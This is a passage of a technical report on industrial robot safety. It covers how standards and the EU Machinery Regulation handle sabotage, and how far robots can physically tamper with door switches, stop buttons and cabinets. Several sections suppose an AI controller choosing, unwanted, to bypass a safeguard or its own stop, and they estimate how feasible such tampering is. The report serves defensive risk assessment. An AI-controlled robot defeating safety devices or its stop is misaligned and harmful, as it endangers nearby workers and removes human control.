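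Manufacturers reduce the danger of losing power in different ways. Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate, a Bay Area company, puts its robots on wheels and places the battery in the base, where its weight keeps them upright. A robot that stays upright without power can use a simpler stop circuit, although its arms may still sag or drop what they are holding.

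Digit 5 can also sit down if a person comes close. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, presents this as one of several responses that depend on the kind of human presence the robot detects. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers these responses. A seated robot has less far to fall if its power then fails, but it needs working motors to sit down. Agility expects to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well this works in ordinary factories. The Digits already at work stay behind barriers because Agility judged that the on-board controller and category 1 stop were not enough to protect people nearby.

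No published ISO standard covers this problem for industrial robots. According to the proposal for a new one, summarised by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The industrial robot standard does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial workplaces.

The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. According to *Robotics*, ISO's entry for the draft, it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The draft covers intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace.

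The work is at an early stage. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that it involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told the outlet that the group had to consider new hazards such as falls after a loss of power. As of September 2026, the text was still a committee draft, and according to TecnoAndroid, ISO's member countries had yet to vote on it. The group aims to publish around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

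Until then, a manufacturer can say it follows the draft, but the requirements may still change. A buyer should ask for test results from the actual robot, including what it does when it loses its signal, main computer or battery power while walking with a load.

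## Checking what safety standards assume about deliberate sabotage

The door interlock of the milling cell may be certified to performance level d under ISO 13849-1, but that level covers only the failure of parts. To find out whether a standard covers sabotage or leaves it to others, the assessor has to read its scope.

A CE mark is weaker evidence, because often nobody outside the manufacturer has checked the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, manufacturers assess their own products and declare conformity themselves for products not listed in Annex I. The list includes light curtains and safety controllers, but not ordinary robot cells.

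### Misuse without malice

ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, requires designers to consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples include reflex reactions when something goes wrong, carelessness, taking the line of least resistance, and pressure to keep the machine running. Designers therefore have to expect that an operator may bypass a door to clear 15 jams a shift, because this behaviour fits the last two examples.

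None of the people in these examples wants to injure a colleague or prevent others from stopping the machine. Sabotage can also be predictable, for instance during a bitter labour dispute. But ISO/TR 22100-4, ISO's 2018 guide to IT security for machinery, describes every intentional violation of a machine, such as sabotage or spying, as in effect a criminal act. It concludes that such acts are outside safety legislation and therefore outside the safety standards that support it.

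The interlock standard, ISO 14119, relies on the same concept of foreseeable behaviour. Its measures also hinder a saboteur who tries a coin, a screwdriver or a spare key. But they discourage workers mainly by making defeat more trouble than it is worth, which has little effect on a saboteur willing to spend an evening on it or use an angle grinder.

The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale, at least for defeat by workers. *Defeating of safeguards*, guidance from IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for CE marking, says that manufacturers who learn that people regularly bypass one of their safeguards must analyse the causes and, if necessary, act. A site that finds workers regularly bypassing a safeguard should therefore tell the manufacturer.

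### Security guidance that leaves out physical tampering

ISO wrote ISO/TR 22100-4 because someone with remote access to a machine could, for example, raise its speed to a dangerous level or falsify its error messages. ISO considers it reasonable for manufacturers to think about such attacks, even though ISO 12100 leaves out intentional abuse. But the guide "does not address the bypass or defeat of risk reduction measures through physical manipulation". ISO still lists the 2018 edition as current.

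A saboteur who disables the milling cell's door switch by hand is therefore outside ISO 12100 because of the intent and outside ISO/TR 22100-4 because of the method. If the same person disabled the interlock over a network, ISO/TR 22100-4 would apply, although the danger to a worker behind the door would be the same.

The guide includes some physical measures, such as locks and restricted access to USB and Ethernet sockets, but these protect data connections. It also recommends hardware, such as an emergency stop, that can bring the machine to a safe state during a severe attack. ISO thus relies on the emergency stop as a last resort against an attacker, but does not consider an attacker who has already disabled it by hand.

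According to the guide, a machine with no direct or indirect interface to external IT systems is not vulnerable to IT attacks. This was a sensible simplification in 2018, but it is less safe at a site where networked robots have usable hands. It holds only if no connected robot can reach the machine, because someone who takes over a mobile robot could use it to tamper with a milling cell that has no network connection.

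ISO also rates how much different attacks matter for safety. It rates theft of know-how as irrelevant and an attack on infrastructure or people, such as a terrorist act, as likely to matter. It rates an attack intended to create a hazard for machinery or people as only "unlikely but possible". That is an odd rating for an attack intended to endanger people, unless ISO meant that such attacks are rare. ISO gives no data for these ratings, so an assessor should not use them as probabilities.

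### Standards for controls and robots

The standards for safety controls and industrial robots differ in how they treat malicious acts.

| Standard | Malicious acts through software or networks | Malicious physical tampering |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Part of the hazard analysis | Part of the hazard analysis, without specific measures |
| ISO 13849-1:2023 | No specific measures | No specific measures |
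| IEC 62061 (2021) | A short clause that refers to other documents | No specific measures |
| IEC TS 63074 (2023) | Covered | Excluded |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Covered where they affect safety | No specific measures |

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, goes furthest. It requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. If these are reasonably foreseeable, it recommends analysing the security threats and then the system's vulnerabilities. For methods, it refers mainly to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. A manufacturer that claims full conformity with IEC 61508 should therefore be able to show what it decided about malicious acts. If it decided they were not foreseeable, the assessor should ask why.

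Machine builders more often work with ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 lists physical security among the subjects it provides no specific measures for, and refers readers to ISO/TR 22100-4 and IEC 63074. Both of those documents exclude physical sabotage. IEC 63074 covers deliberate attacks on safety controls, but leaves out changes to the wiring, exchanged components and physical bypassing.

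The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, added cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. If a robot's speed and force limits are software settings, its manufacturer therefore has to consider whether an attacker could change them. But the standard covers attacks on a robot and its cell, and does not cover a robot that tampers with a neighbouring machine.

### European requirements from 2027

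From January 2027, section 1.2.1(a) of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The requirement applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so the manufacturer still has to judge which attempts are foreseeable. In 2018, ISO argued that safety standards can ignore sabotage because safety law does, but that argument will no longer fully hold in the EU.

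Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to protect software and data against accidental and intentional corruption if the machine needs them to meet the safety requirements. Manufacturers must also protect hardware that transmits signals or data relevant to connecting to or accessing this software. The machine must collect evidence of interventions in the software and in that hardware, whether legitimate or not.

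Section 1.1.9 clearly covers a service port on the safety controller. It probably does not apply to somebody who unscrews a door switch, because the signal the switch transmits does not give access to software. In its official request for standards, the European Commission describes the new requirement as protecting safety functions in products "with digital elements", which supports this narrow reading.

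Section 1.4.1(d) fits physical tampering better. It requires guards and protective devices that are "not easy to by-pass or render non-operational", whatever the motive. A saboteur with time and tools could still defeat a device that meets this requirement. Section 1.2.1(a), the clause on malicious attempts, may also apply, since its wording is not limited to networks. IBF Solutions quotes both provisions in its advice on ordinary defeat, which suggests that some practitioners read Section 1.2.1(a) broadly. No court has ruled on the question because the Regulation does not apply yet.

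Two other requirements in section 1.2.1 are important for robots with AI controllers. First, nothing in the control system may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A robot whose stop button only sends a message to the AI controller would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Second, manufacturers must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator or the machine makes them.

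The new rules do not affect machines already on a site, unless someone modifies one so substantially that they take on the manufacturer's duties. Type-examination certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), products with such certificates must still meet the new cybersecurity and AI requirements where these apply. If an independent body has to assess them, it can issue a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone. An unexpired certificate for a light curtain sold in 2027 may therefore not cover malicious attempts, and the assessor should ask whether there is a supplement.

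Manufacturers have tried to delay part of this. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) is a joint request from CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, and other industry groups. IBF Solutions reports that industry wanted section 1.1.9 and the logging duty in 1.2.1(f) to start on 11 December 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, begins to apply. The request did not cover 1.2.1(a), the clause on malicious attempts. In April 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it foresaw no delay.

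The rules for AI in machinery are less settled. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that in May 2026 the EU removed machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the AI Act. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe is right that the Regulation currently lacks equivalent obligations on matters such as data governance, but its argument that there are none overlooks some existing requirements. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and an independent body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that carry out safety functions. An AI controller that only decides what a robot does, and leaves the safety functions to a separate safety controller, does not need this assessment.

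### EN 50742 and its limits

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, is preparing EN 50742 to help manufacturers meet these requirements. According to the published summary of the draft, the standard should cover section 1.1.9 and the related points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1.

The December 2025 draft of EN 50742 applies to software, data and hardware components that can transmit signals or data, if they could affect the machine's safety. It covers both accidental and intentional corruption, including malicious corruption. This scope could include a door switch, but the product requirements concern interfaces, cryptography, logs and software versions. A manufacturer's claim to follow EN 50742 is therefore not evidence that anyone has considered whether a person or robot could physically tamper with the switch. The draft also excludes the role of the user and all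 machinery installed before its publication.

Manufacturers can use either the IEC 62443 series or the draft standard's own method, which IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes. In that method, the manufacturer first identifies the parts of the control system whose corruption would affect safety, then examines how exposed the machine is, what a potential attacker could do and how much time the attacker would have. The manufacturer uses these findings to assign each safety function a level, from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for attacks that are highly probable or almost certain.

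This scale seems to contradict the draft's introduction, which states that nobody can predict the probability of someone using a vulnerability maliciously. The two are compatible if the levels measure how easily an attack would succeed rather than how often someone will want to try. This distinction is also useful for physical sabotage, because an assessor can estimate how long a person with ordinary tools would need to defeat a door switch but has no comparable way to estimate how many people on the site intend harm.

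One requirement does call for a physical measure. If a machine cannot reasonably record interventions digitally, the manufacturer must provide physical evidence of them instead, such as a seal that shows damage. A seal on the milling cell's electrical cabinet would show that someone had been inside, as long as somebody checked it regularly, but it would not keep anyone out.

In early October 2026, CENELEC's members were voting on the final draft, FprEN 50742:2026. The plan in April had been to publish the standard that month. Manufacturers who follow the standard will be legally presumed to meet the requirements only after it is published and the EU lists it in its Official Journal. An EU cybersecurity certificate can give the same presumption, but only for the requirements it covers.

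Official guidance is also incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved a provisional chapter on protection against corruption. The chapter is not legally binding, and the editors of the guide had not yet agreed on the explanations for AI safety functions.

### Whether a robot counts as a third party

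Suppose the mobile robot beside the milling cell bypasses the door switch, and a worker then walks in while the arm is moving. The Regulation classifies this differently depending on why the robot bypassed the switch.

| Why the robot bypassed the switch | Closest category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider took over its AI controller | Malicious attempt by a third party | The outsider attacked the robot, but the safeguard belongs to the cell |
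| An employee told it to clear jams without waiting for the arm to stop | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The instruction is predictable, but the robot's way of carrying it out may not be |
| The AI controller chose to, and nobody wanted it | Fault or error in the control system | The hardware and software may have worked as the manufacturer built them |

The Regulation does not define "third party". On an ordinary reading, the term means the person or organisation behind an attack, even if they use a robot to carry it out. It is less clear whether the term includes a disgruntled employee, who is an insider and may know the machine better than any outsider. A manufacturer who considers only outside attacks could miss the people with the easiest access.

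If no person directed the act, there is no third party, and the act is not misuse either, because the definition of misuse refers to human behaviour. The remaining option is to treat it as a fault, and Section 1.2.1 requires that neither faults in a control system nor errors in its logic lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer might argue that a trained AI system that makes an unwanted choice is not faulty, since every part of it is working. That argument is weak if the choice exposes a worker to a moving arm, but a court could accept it.

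The rule about the defined task and movement space avoids this argument, because tampering with another machine's door is outside the robot's task whatever the reason. However, the rule applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". People could dispute whether this includes a robot whose AI controller stopped learning before delivery.

These duties fall mainly on the robot's manufacturer. The manufacturer of the milling cell has to make the door switch hard to bypass, but may not know the robot exists. The Regulation requires manufacturers to assess interactions between machines arranged to work as an integral whole. This could apply to a robot that loads the cell, but probably not to one that only drives past it. For a robot that only drives past, whoever runs the site has to consider what it could do to the cell.

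The legal category affects who is liable and which manufacturer should answer the assessor's questions, but it doesn't change the danger to the worker behind the door. A physical assessment can therefore start from the act, such as bypassing a switch or disabling a stop button, and cover all three causes at once.

### Comparing failure rates with defeat rates

The upper limit for performance level d is one dangerous failure per million hours. If the milling cell runs for 4,000 hours a year, the chance that its door interlock fails dangerously during the year is at most about

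0.000001 × 4,000 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Respondents to the IFA survey estimated that 10% of machines had a permanently defeated safeguard. That is 25 times the 0.4% figure, but the two percentages measure different things. The 0.4% is the chance that one safety function newly fails within a year, which engineers calculate from component data. The 10% is the share of machines with any safeguard defeated at a given moment, and it comes from people's impressions. A door switch bypassed in 2023 and never restored counts towards the 10% in every later year.

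To compare defeat and failure properly, an assessor has to express both as the share of machines without full protection at a given moment. For failures, this share depends on how long they go unnoticed. If the average is half a year, about 0.2% of interlocks at the limit of level d are out of action at any moment, and about 0.6% of machines with three such safety functions lack full protection. Defeat would then still be about 17 times as common as failure. With monitored circuits and frequent use, failures should be noticed much sooner, which would make the difference larger.

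The conversion in the other direction requires the average duration of a defeat, *D*, in years. If a share *p* of machines is defeated at any moment and this share is stable, the number of new defeats per intact machine per year is

*p* / ((1 − *p*) × *D*)

With *p* at 10%, this gives 0.06 new defeats a year if defeats last two years on average, and 0.44 if they last three months. Neither German survey measured how long defeats last, so nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

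For a site with 20 such machines, each with one interlock at the limit of level d, the calculation predicts one dangerous failure about every 12 years. The survey suggests that two of the machines have a permanently defeated safeguard today. Upgrading all the interlocks to level e would reduce the share out of action because of failures from 0.2% to 0.02% or less, but would not change the 10% of machines with a defeated safeguard. Performance levels still matter because people who never bypass safeguards depend on them.

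Neither figure includes sabotage, so adding them together would mean assuming, with no finding to support it, that the risk from saboteurs is zero.

### Whether safety standards should deal with malice

ISO has good reasons for separating safety from security. The danger from a gap between a robot arm and a fence stays the same over the years, whereas attackers keep changing their methods. Manufacturers deal with most safety risks once, before first use, but security needs continuing work from the manufacturer, the integrator and the user. Safety measures should also be obvious to the people they protect, while security measures often work better if few people know the details.

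Including sabotage would also undermine the reliability calculation, because a performance level is useful only if another engineer can check the figures behind it, and nobody could check a figure for the probability of sabotage. A duty to resist every saboteur would have no limit, because a large enough tool can break any fence. The employer decides who may enter the building, not the manufacturer, and the IEC 62443 series already expects plant operators to control physical access.

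This division of labour leaves out physical sabotage. The security documents that ISO 13849-1 refers to exclude it, and access control does little against a worker or robot that is allowed to be there. The technical remedies for sabotage also overlap with those for shortcuts taken by hurried workers. A permanently fixed, concealed switch resists both, so considering sabotage as well adds little to the designer's work.

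A designer does not need to know how likely sabotage is. ISO 14119 specifies the tools that an interlock must withstand, but it does not estimate how often workers will use them. A standard could specify a saboteur in the same way, for instance as one person with the site's workshop tools and half an hour alone with the machine. For robots, it could specify reach, gripping force and a set of tools.

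The best approach is probably close to that of IEC 61508, which excludes malicious acts from the failure rate but includes them in the hazard analysis. Security standards can continue to cover network attacks, since they have methods for them. Physical sabotage should be part of the machine's risk assessment, because the people who write it know where the switches and cables are.

ISO is revising ISO 12100. When the Commission's experts discussed the draft in April 2026, they were concerned about an apparent conflict with the Machinery Regulation, not about deliberate sabotage. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed guards and interlocked doors are impractical. If those alternatives are sensors and software, more of a machine's protection would depend on parts that an attacker can change without touching a fence.

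For the milling cell, an assessor can ask the robot's supplier for its security analysis and the cell's manufacturer for its risk assessment. Each should have an entry for a person or robot deliberately and physically disabling the door switch or the emergency stop. If neither document has this entry, the site has to write one.

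## Rating whether robots have the manual skill to tamper with safety devices

An assessor writing a site's own entry for a robot disabling the door switch needs to know how much of that job a robot can do. By late 2026, robots could travel to a machine and move ordinary objects without help. They could also plug in connectors and remove screws, but in most trials a person had first put the plug in the gripper, mounted the tool on the arm or set up the work in front of the camera. None of these trials involved a door switch, an emergency stop or a light curtain, so the assessor has to judge from similar tasks.

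Tampering by hand can involve seven general abilities: getting to the device, finding a small part, covering or moving an object, turning fasteners, opening an enclosure, handling cables and connectors, and using a hand tool. Few acts need all seven. A robot needs only two to leave a crate against a guard door, but could need five or six to change something inside an electrical cabinet.

### What a success rate leaves out

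A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether a person or an AI controlled the robot. In some trials an operator steered it remotely, which shows what its hands can do but not whether its AI controller could do the task alone. Such results matter most for cases where an outsider takes over the robot and supplies the judgement. Autonomous trials are better evidence about an AI controller acting by itself. In many of them, though, engineers had arranged the lighting, the tool and the position of the work, and a robot tampering with a machine would not have that help.

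The number of trials also matters, because a few trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%. *Maintenance automation* (2025) covers five trials of each of four autonomous maintenance jobs, one of which includes removing a screwed-on cover. Even five successes in five trials would be compatible with a true success rate of little more than half.

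The results also come from different robots, and no existing robot combines the best figures for all seven abilities. An assessor should look first for results from the model on site. The best figures from other models give an upper estimate of what that model might do after an update.

### Getting there and moving objects

Getting to the machine is the easiest part of tampering for a robot. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that autonomous navigation was already in commercial use, with robots delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting infrastructure in remote places. New surroundings can still cause problems, especially for legged robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that walked well on almost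 every surface but tripped on one very high-friction carpet.

Robots also move objects in commercial work. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person could. Both robots have limits that matter here. Vulcan can hardly move about and works in an area without people, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place.

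Humanoids are less reliable but can do more kinds of work. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, ran Google DeepMind's AI model Gemini Robotics 2.5. It moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each vehicle needed, with a success rate of 96%. Apptronik's chief executive said that the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of extra training, so the robot was not new to the task.

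UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes the work as assembly, but Infobae, which gives more detail, reports that the robot sorted loose parts. Neither outlet gives the number of attempts. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% gap to be hard to close.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested nine general-purpose language models on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. It practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot balanced.

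The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, and that Astra also earned them on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it completed only 21 of 60 attempts (35%) on the other six. The robots grasped objects poorly. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack, and every robot that got a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between its palms.

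Both results support the view that a humanoid could reach a machine and leave something next to it, but neither is evidence that a robot can handle wiring. The Mercedes robot moved loose, rigid brackets that it could put down anywhere in the right tray. A wire bends when the gripper pushes it, and one end is usually fixed. The simulated robot was even further from being able to handle wiring, because it had trouble closing its fingers round a plate.

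Covering a sensor takes about the same skill as putting a bracket in a tray. But a covered sensor normally stops the machine, so a robot that can only do this is more likely to cause downtime than to leave a machine running unprotected.

### Screws and covers

The clearest evidence of how much preparation helps a robot comes from removing screws. *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026) compares three ways of telling a robot where the screws and nuts are. In the first, a person placed the nut-runner, a powered tool for turning screws and nuts, on each fastener beforehand. In the second, the robot relied on one camera scan of the whole assembly. In the third, it looked again from close up and corrected its aim.

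| How the robot located 204 fasteners | Removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A person taught it each position | 97% | 24 minutes |
| One camera scan | 57% | 29 minutes |
| Camera scan, then correction from close up | 83% | 36 minutes |
| Human worker, for comparison | 100% | 17 minutes |

If a cover has four screws and each attempt is independent, a robot that knows the positions would remove all four 89% of the time, one that corrects its aim 47%, and one that relies on a single scan 11%. With a short extension on the nut-runner, the success rate per screw at taught positions fell from 97% to 47%, because the short tool could not search around the screw head or give way enough to settle on it.

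Taking hard drives apart poses the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Graph-Based Adaptive Planning for Coordinated Dual-Arm Robotic Disassembly of Electronic Devices (eGRAP)* (2026), a two-armed robot removed about three of the seven lid screws using only coarse positioning, and all seven with a small close-up camera. A full teardown took up to 22 minutes in a purpose-built set-up.

Dirt is another obstacle. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (2026) describes a robot that unscrewed and lifted the covers of used products. It completed 72 of 92 units, or 78%, in a little over three minutes each. But the test began with 120 units, and the researchers excluded 28, including some with cracked housings or screws hidden by grime or spider webs. Counting the excluded units as failures lowers the rate to 60%. That may be the fairer comparison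 for the door switch on a milling cell, which is exposed to coolant and metal chips.

These covers came off products that robots had been set up to dismantle. An electrical cabinet usually has a hinged door with a lock, which needs a key rather than a screwdriver. The American company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot inserting and turning a key in a lockbox and a door. According to Rivière and Denain, the robot took about five times as long as a person, and the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of tasks that included these. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it was trained on the same locks.

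Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* adds that the robot had no force sensing and learned from video of people steering it through the task hundreds of times. If the key has been removed, a locked cabinet is therefore still a real obstacle to a robot that has not practiced on that lock.

### Cables and connectors

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result on connectors in *Contact Harness*. They connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model not trained for the task, to a robot arm with cameras, force sensors and touch sensors. After each small movement, the model used new images and sensor readings to choose the next one. A much faster control program limited the force between decisions, because the model needs seconds for each decision and contact can change within hundredths of a second.

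The arm fully inserted 136 of 150 plugs across 15 types. It succeeded every time with the five easiest types, 94% of the time with the middle group and 78% with the smallest or tightest. When the team moved to the sockets of a real PC and changed the lighting, background and position, the arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. An insertion took a little over six minutes on average, and the model spent about 90% of that time on reasoning and observation. In a faster service mode, with ten insertions in a row so that the model could reuse what it had learned, a power plug took 96 seconds.

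Each trial began with the plug in the gripper and the socket in the camera's view. The robot did not have to find the cable, pick it up, turn it round or pull anything out first. The result is good evidence that a robot can make a precise connection, but it doesn't show whether the robot could rearrange the wires behind a terminal strip.

Understanding Robots reports that, on a different benchmark, GPT-6 Astra struggled with precise manipulation and did best on tasks that needed general knowledge. The control software probably explains much of the difference. In simulation, Shan and colleagues' system inserted a stiff peg in 8 of 10 attempts, but it never succeeded when either the written task instructions or the program that limits force was removed.

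Other robots handle cables well if engineers have built the process around them.

| Task | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Insert and solder cables in motors | 322 of 324 | Autonomous, on a production run in a prepared cell |
| Push ribbon-cable terminals into a housing | 67 of 80 | Autonomous, purpose-built system |
| Insert vehicle wiring connectors | Over 90% on average | Autonomous, trained on human demonstrations |
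| Insert connectors in battery packs | 99%, according to the operator | Humanoids in a factory |

The first result is from *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), whose robot was only about 13% slower than experienced workers. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) covers the ribbon cables, and *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) covers the vehicle connectors. The battery figure is a claim by the Chinese manufacturer CATL. Rivière and Denain consider it notable because those connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag.

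Work on electrical cabinets is at an earlier stage. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) deals with snapping terminal blocks onto a mounting rail before the cabinet is wired, again with the part already in the gripper. A cabinet in use is full of wires that look alike, so a robot would need a wiring diagram or testing to choose the right one, as well as dexterity. A language model may be good at reading the diagram.

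### Tools and switches

Most robots in the screw trials had the tool fixed to the arm. To use an ordinary hand tool, a robot has to find it, pick it up the right way round and keep it from slipping under load. *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) tests only the first part of this. Its robot lifted a drill from a table in four of five trials and held it briefly. Shan and colleagues' robot peeled vegetables in ten out of ten trials, but the researchers had put the peeler in the gripper and added supports to stop it slipping.

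Robot hands have improved unevenly. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives Google DeepMind's figures for the model it released in July 2026. A humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it used a dustpan successfully 32% of the time. A simple two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time. Taking something apart is easier for these robots than putting it together. This is discouraging for an assessor because removal is a large part of how people defeat door switches.

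Operating switches takes less manual skill. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reviews earlier work in electrical substations. Lin and colleagues automated hanging and removing grounding rods, which connect a switched-off line to earth to protect the people working on it, and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Jia and colleagues built an autonomous robot to operate the buttons, knobs and wheeled breaker units of switchgear. Zhao and colleagues had people remotely operate a Unitree H1 humanoid at an electrical box with buttons, breakers and rotary switches.

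The trials with grounding rods and disconnectors are the closest to tampering with a safety device, because this equipment protects people, although the robots were doing legitimate work. The same skill would let a robot turn a disconnector back on while somebody is inside the machine. Locking the disconnector in the off position protects the worker against this as long as the lock holds and the robot has no key.

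### Six steps in a row

Success rates for single steps look better than the job as a whole. Suppose tampering with a device takes six steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability 0.9. It completes all six with probability

0.9⁶ = 0.53, or 53%.

If the robot can try each step once more after a failure, and failing does no harm, it fails a step only by failing twice. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so each step succeeds 99% of the time and all six succeed with probability 0.99⁶, or 94%. In general, for *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p* and allow one retry, the chance of completing them all is

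(1 − (1 − *p*)²)*ⁿ*

For the ribbon cables, multiplying the success rates of the steps gave a good estimate of the overall success rate. Alignment succeeded 86% of the time, and insertion succeeded 98% of the time after a good alignment. The product is 84.3%, close to the actual overall rate of 83.75%.

*From CAD to POMDP* (2025) shows how much a second attempt can improve a robot's success rate when a miss does no harm. A robot that went only to a screw's expected position unscrewed it 60% of the time. When it could search for the screw after missing it, it succeeded in all 30 attempts. Two independent tries at 60% would succeed only 84% of the time, so searching in a new place is better than repeating the same movement.

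Many failures don't allow a harmless retry. The robot may ruin a screw head, or a part may fall out of reach. The robot may also break something. Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its simulation and told the nine models that it was fragile, and seven of them still broke it at least once. Damage to a stop circuit usually stops the machine and brings somebody to look. If the robot falls over or trips its own stop, it may need a person to restart it.

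A robot also has to detect its own failures. Both failures in the 324 soldering operations occurred because the software registered the cable as in place too early, so the robot carried on. Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's reasoning model from July 2026, correctly classified a task's progress into one of five bands 57% of the time. It scored 91% on recognising the moment when an action was complete or should stop.

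| Six steps at 90% each | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|
| No retries | 53% |
| One retry for every step | 94% |
| One retry for five steps, none for the sixth | 86% |
| One retry for four steps, none for the other two | 78% |
| One retry for every step, but the robot notices only 80% of its failures | 84% |
| One retry for every step, but half of the failures have a cause that a retry cannot fix, such as a rusted screw | 72% |

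The 90% success rate per step is only an example. At 60%, roughly what the robot achieved with a single camera scan, it would complete all six steps about 5% of the time without retries and about 35% of the time with one retry per step. An assessor can use the table to see which property of a safeguard matters most. At 90% per step with one retry each, making two steps irreversible lowers the robot's chance of success only from 94% to 78%, while making one step close to impossible, for instance by removing the key from the site, lowers it to almost zero.

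Even a low chance of success per attempt adds up if the robot can start the whole job again. A robot with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

### The robot's own stop, another robot's and a fixed cabinet

Manual skill is useful only within reach. If the robot's shoulder is at height *h* and its hand reaches a distance *R* from the shoulder, the hand can touch a switch at height *z* only if the shoulder comes within this horizontal distance of it:

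√(*R*² − (*h* − *z*)²)

If the shoulder is at a height of 1.4 metres and the reach is 0.7 metres, a switch at 2 metres can be reached only from within 36 centimetres horizontally, so a fixed barrier half a metre deep in front of it would keep it out of reach. The formula leaves out bending, leaning, stepping onto things and holding a tool, which adds its length to *R*.

Whether a robot can reach a stop button on its own body depends more on its joints than on the length of its arms. A humanoid can probably touch its chest, but its back may be out of reach. The trials with screws and connectors all had robots working on separate objects, usually with a good camera view, so they are weak evidence of what a robot could do to itself. The simplest check is for two people to move each of the robot's hands towards the button and towards the covers over the safety controller and battery, with the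 power off and the robot properly supported. If neither hand can reach a device, that device is safe from the robot acting alone.

Poor visibility is a second limit. The hard-drive robot cleared fewer than half of the lid screws without its close-up camera, and a robot reaching behind its own back may see nothing. A camera on the other wrist could help, and Shan and colleagues used one for a side view of the socket. Any mistake that trips the robot's stop also ends the attempt. A wireless stop button lying on a table would be easier to defeat, because the robot could pick it up and carry it away.

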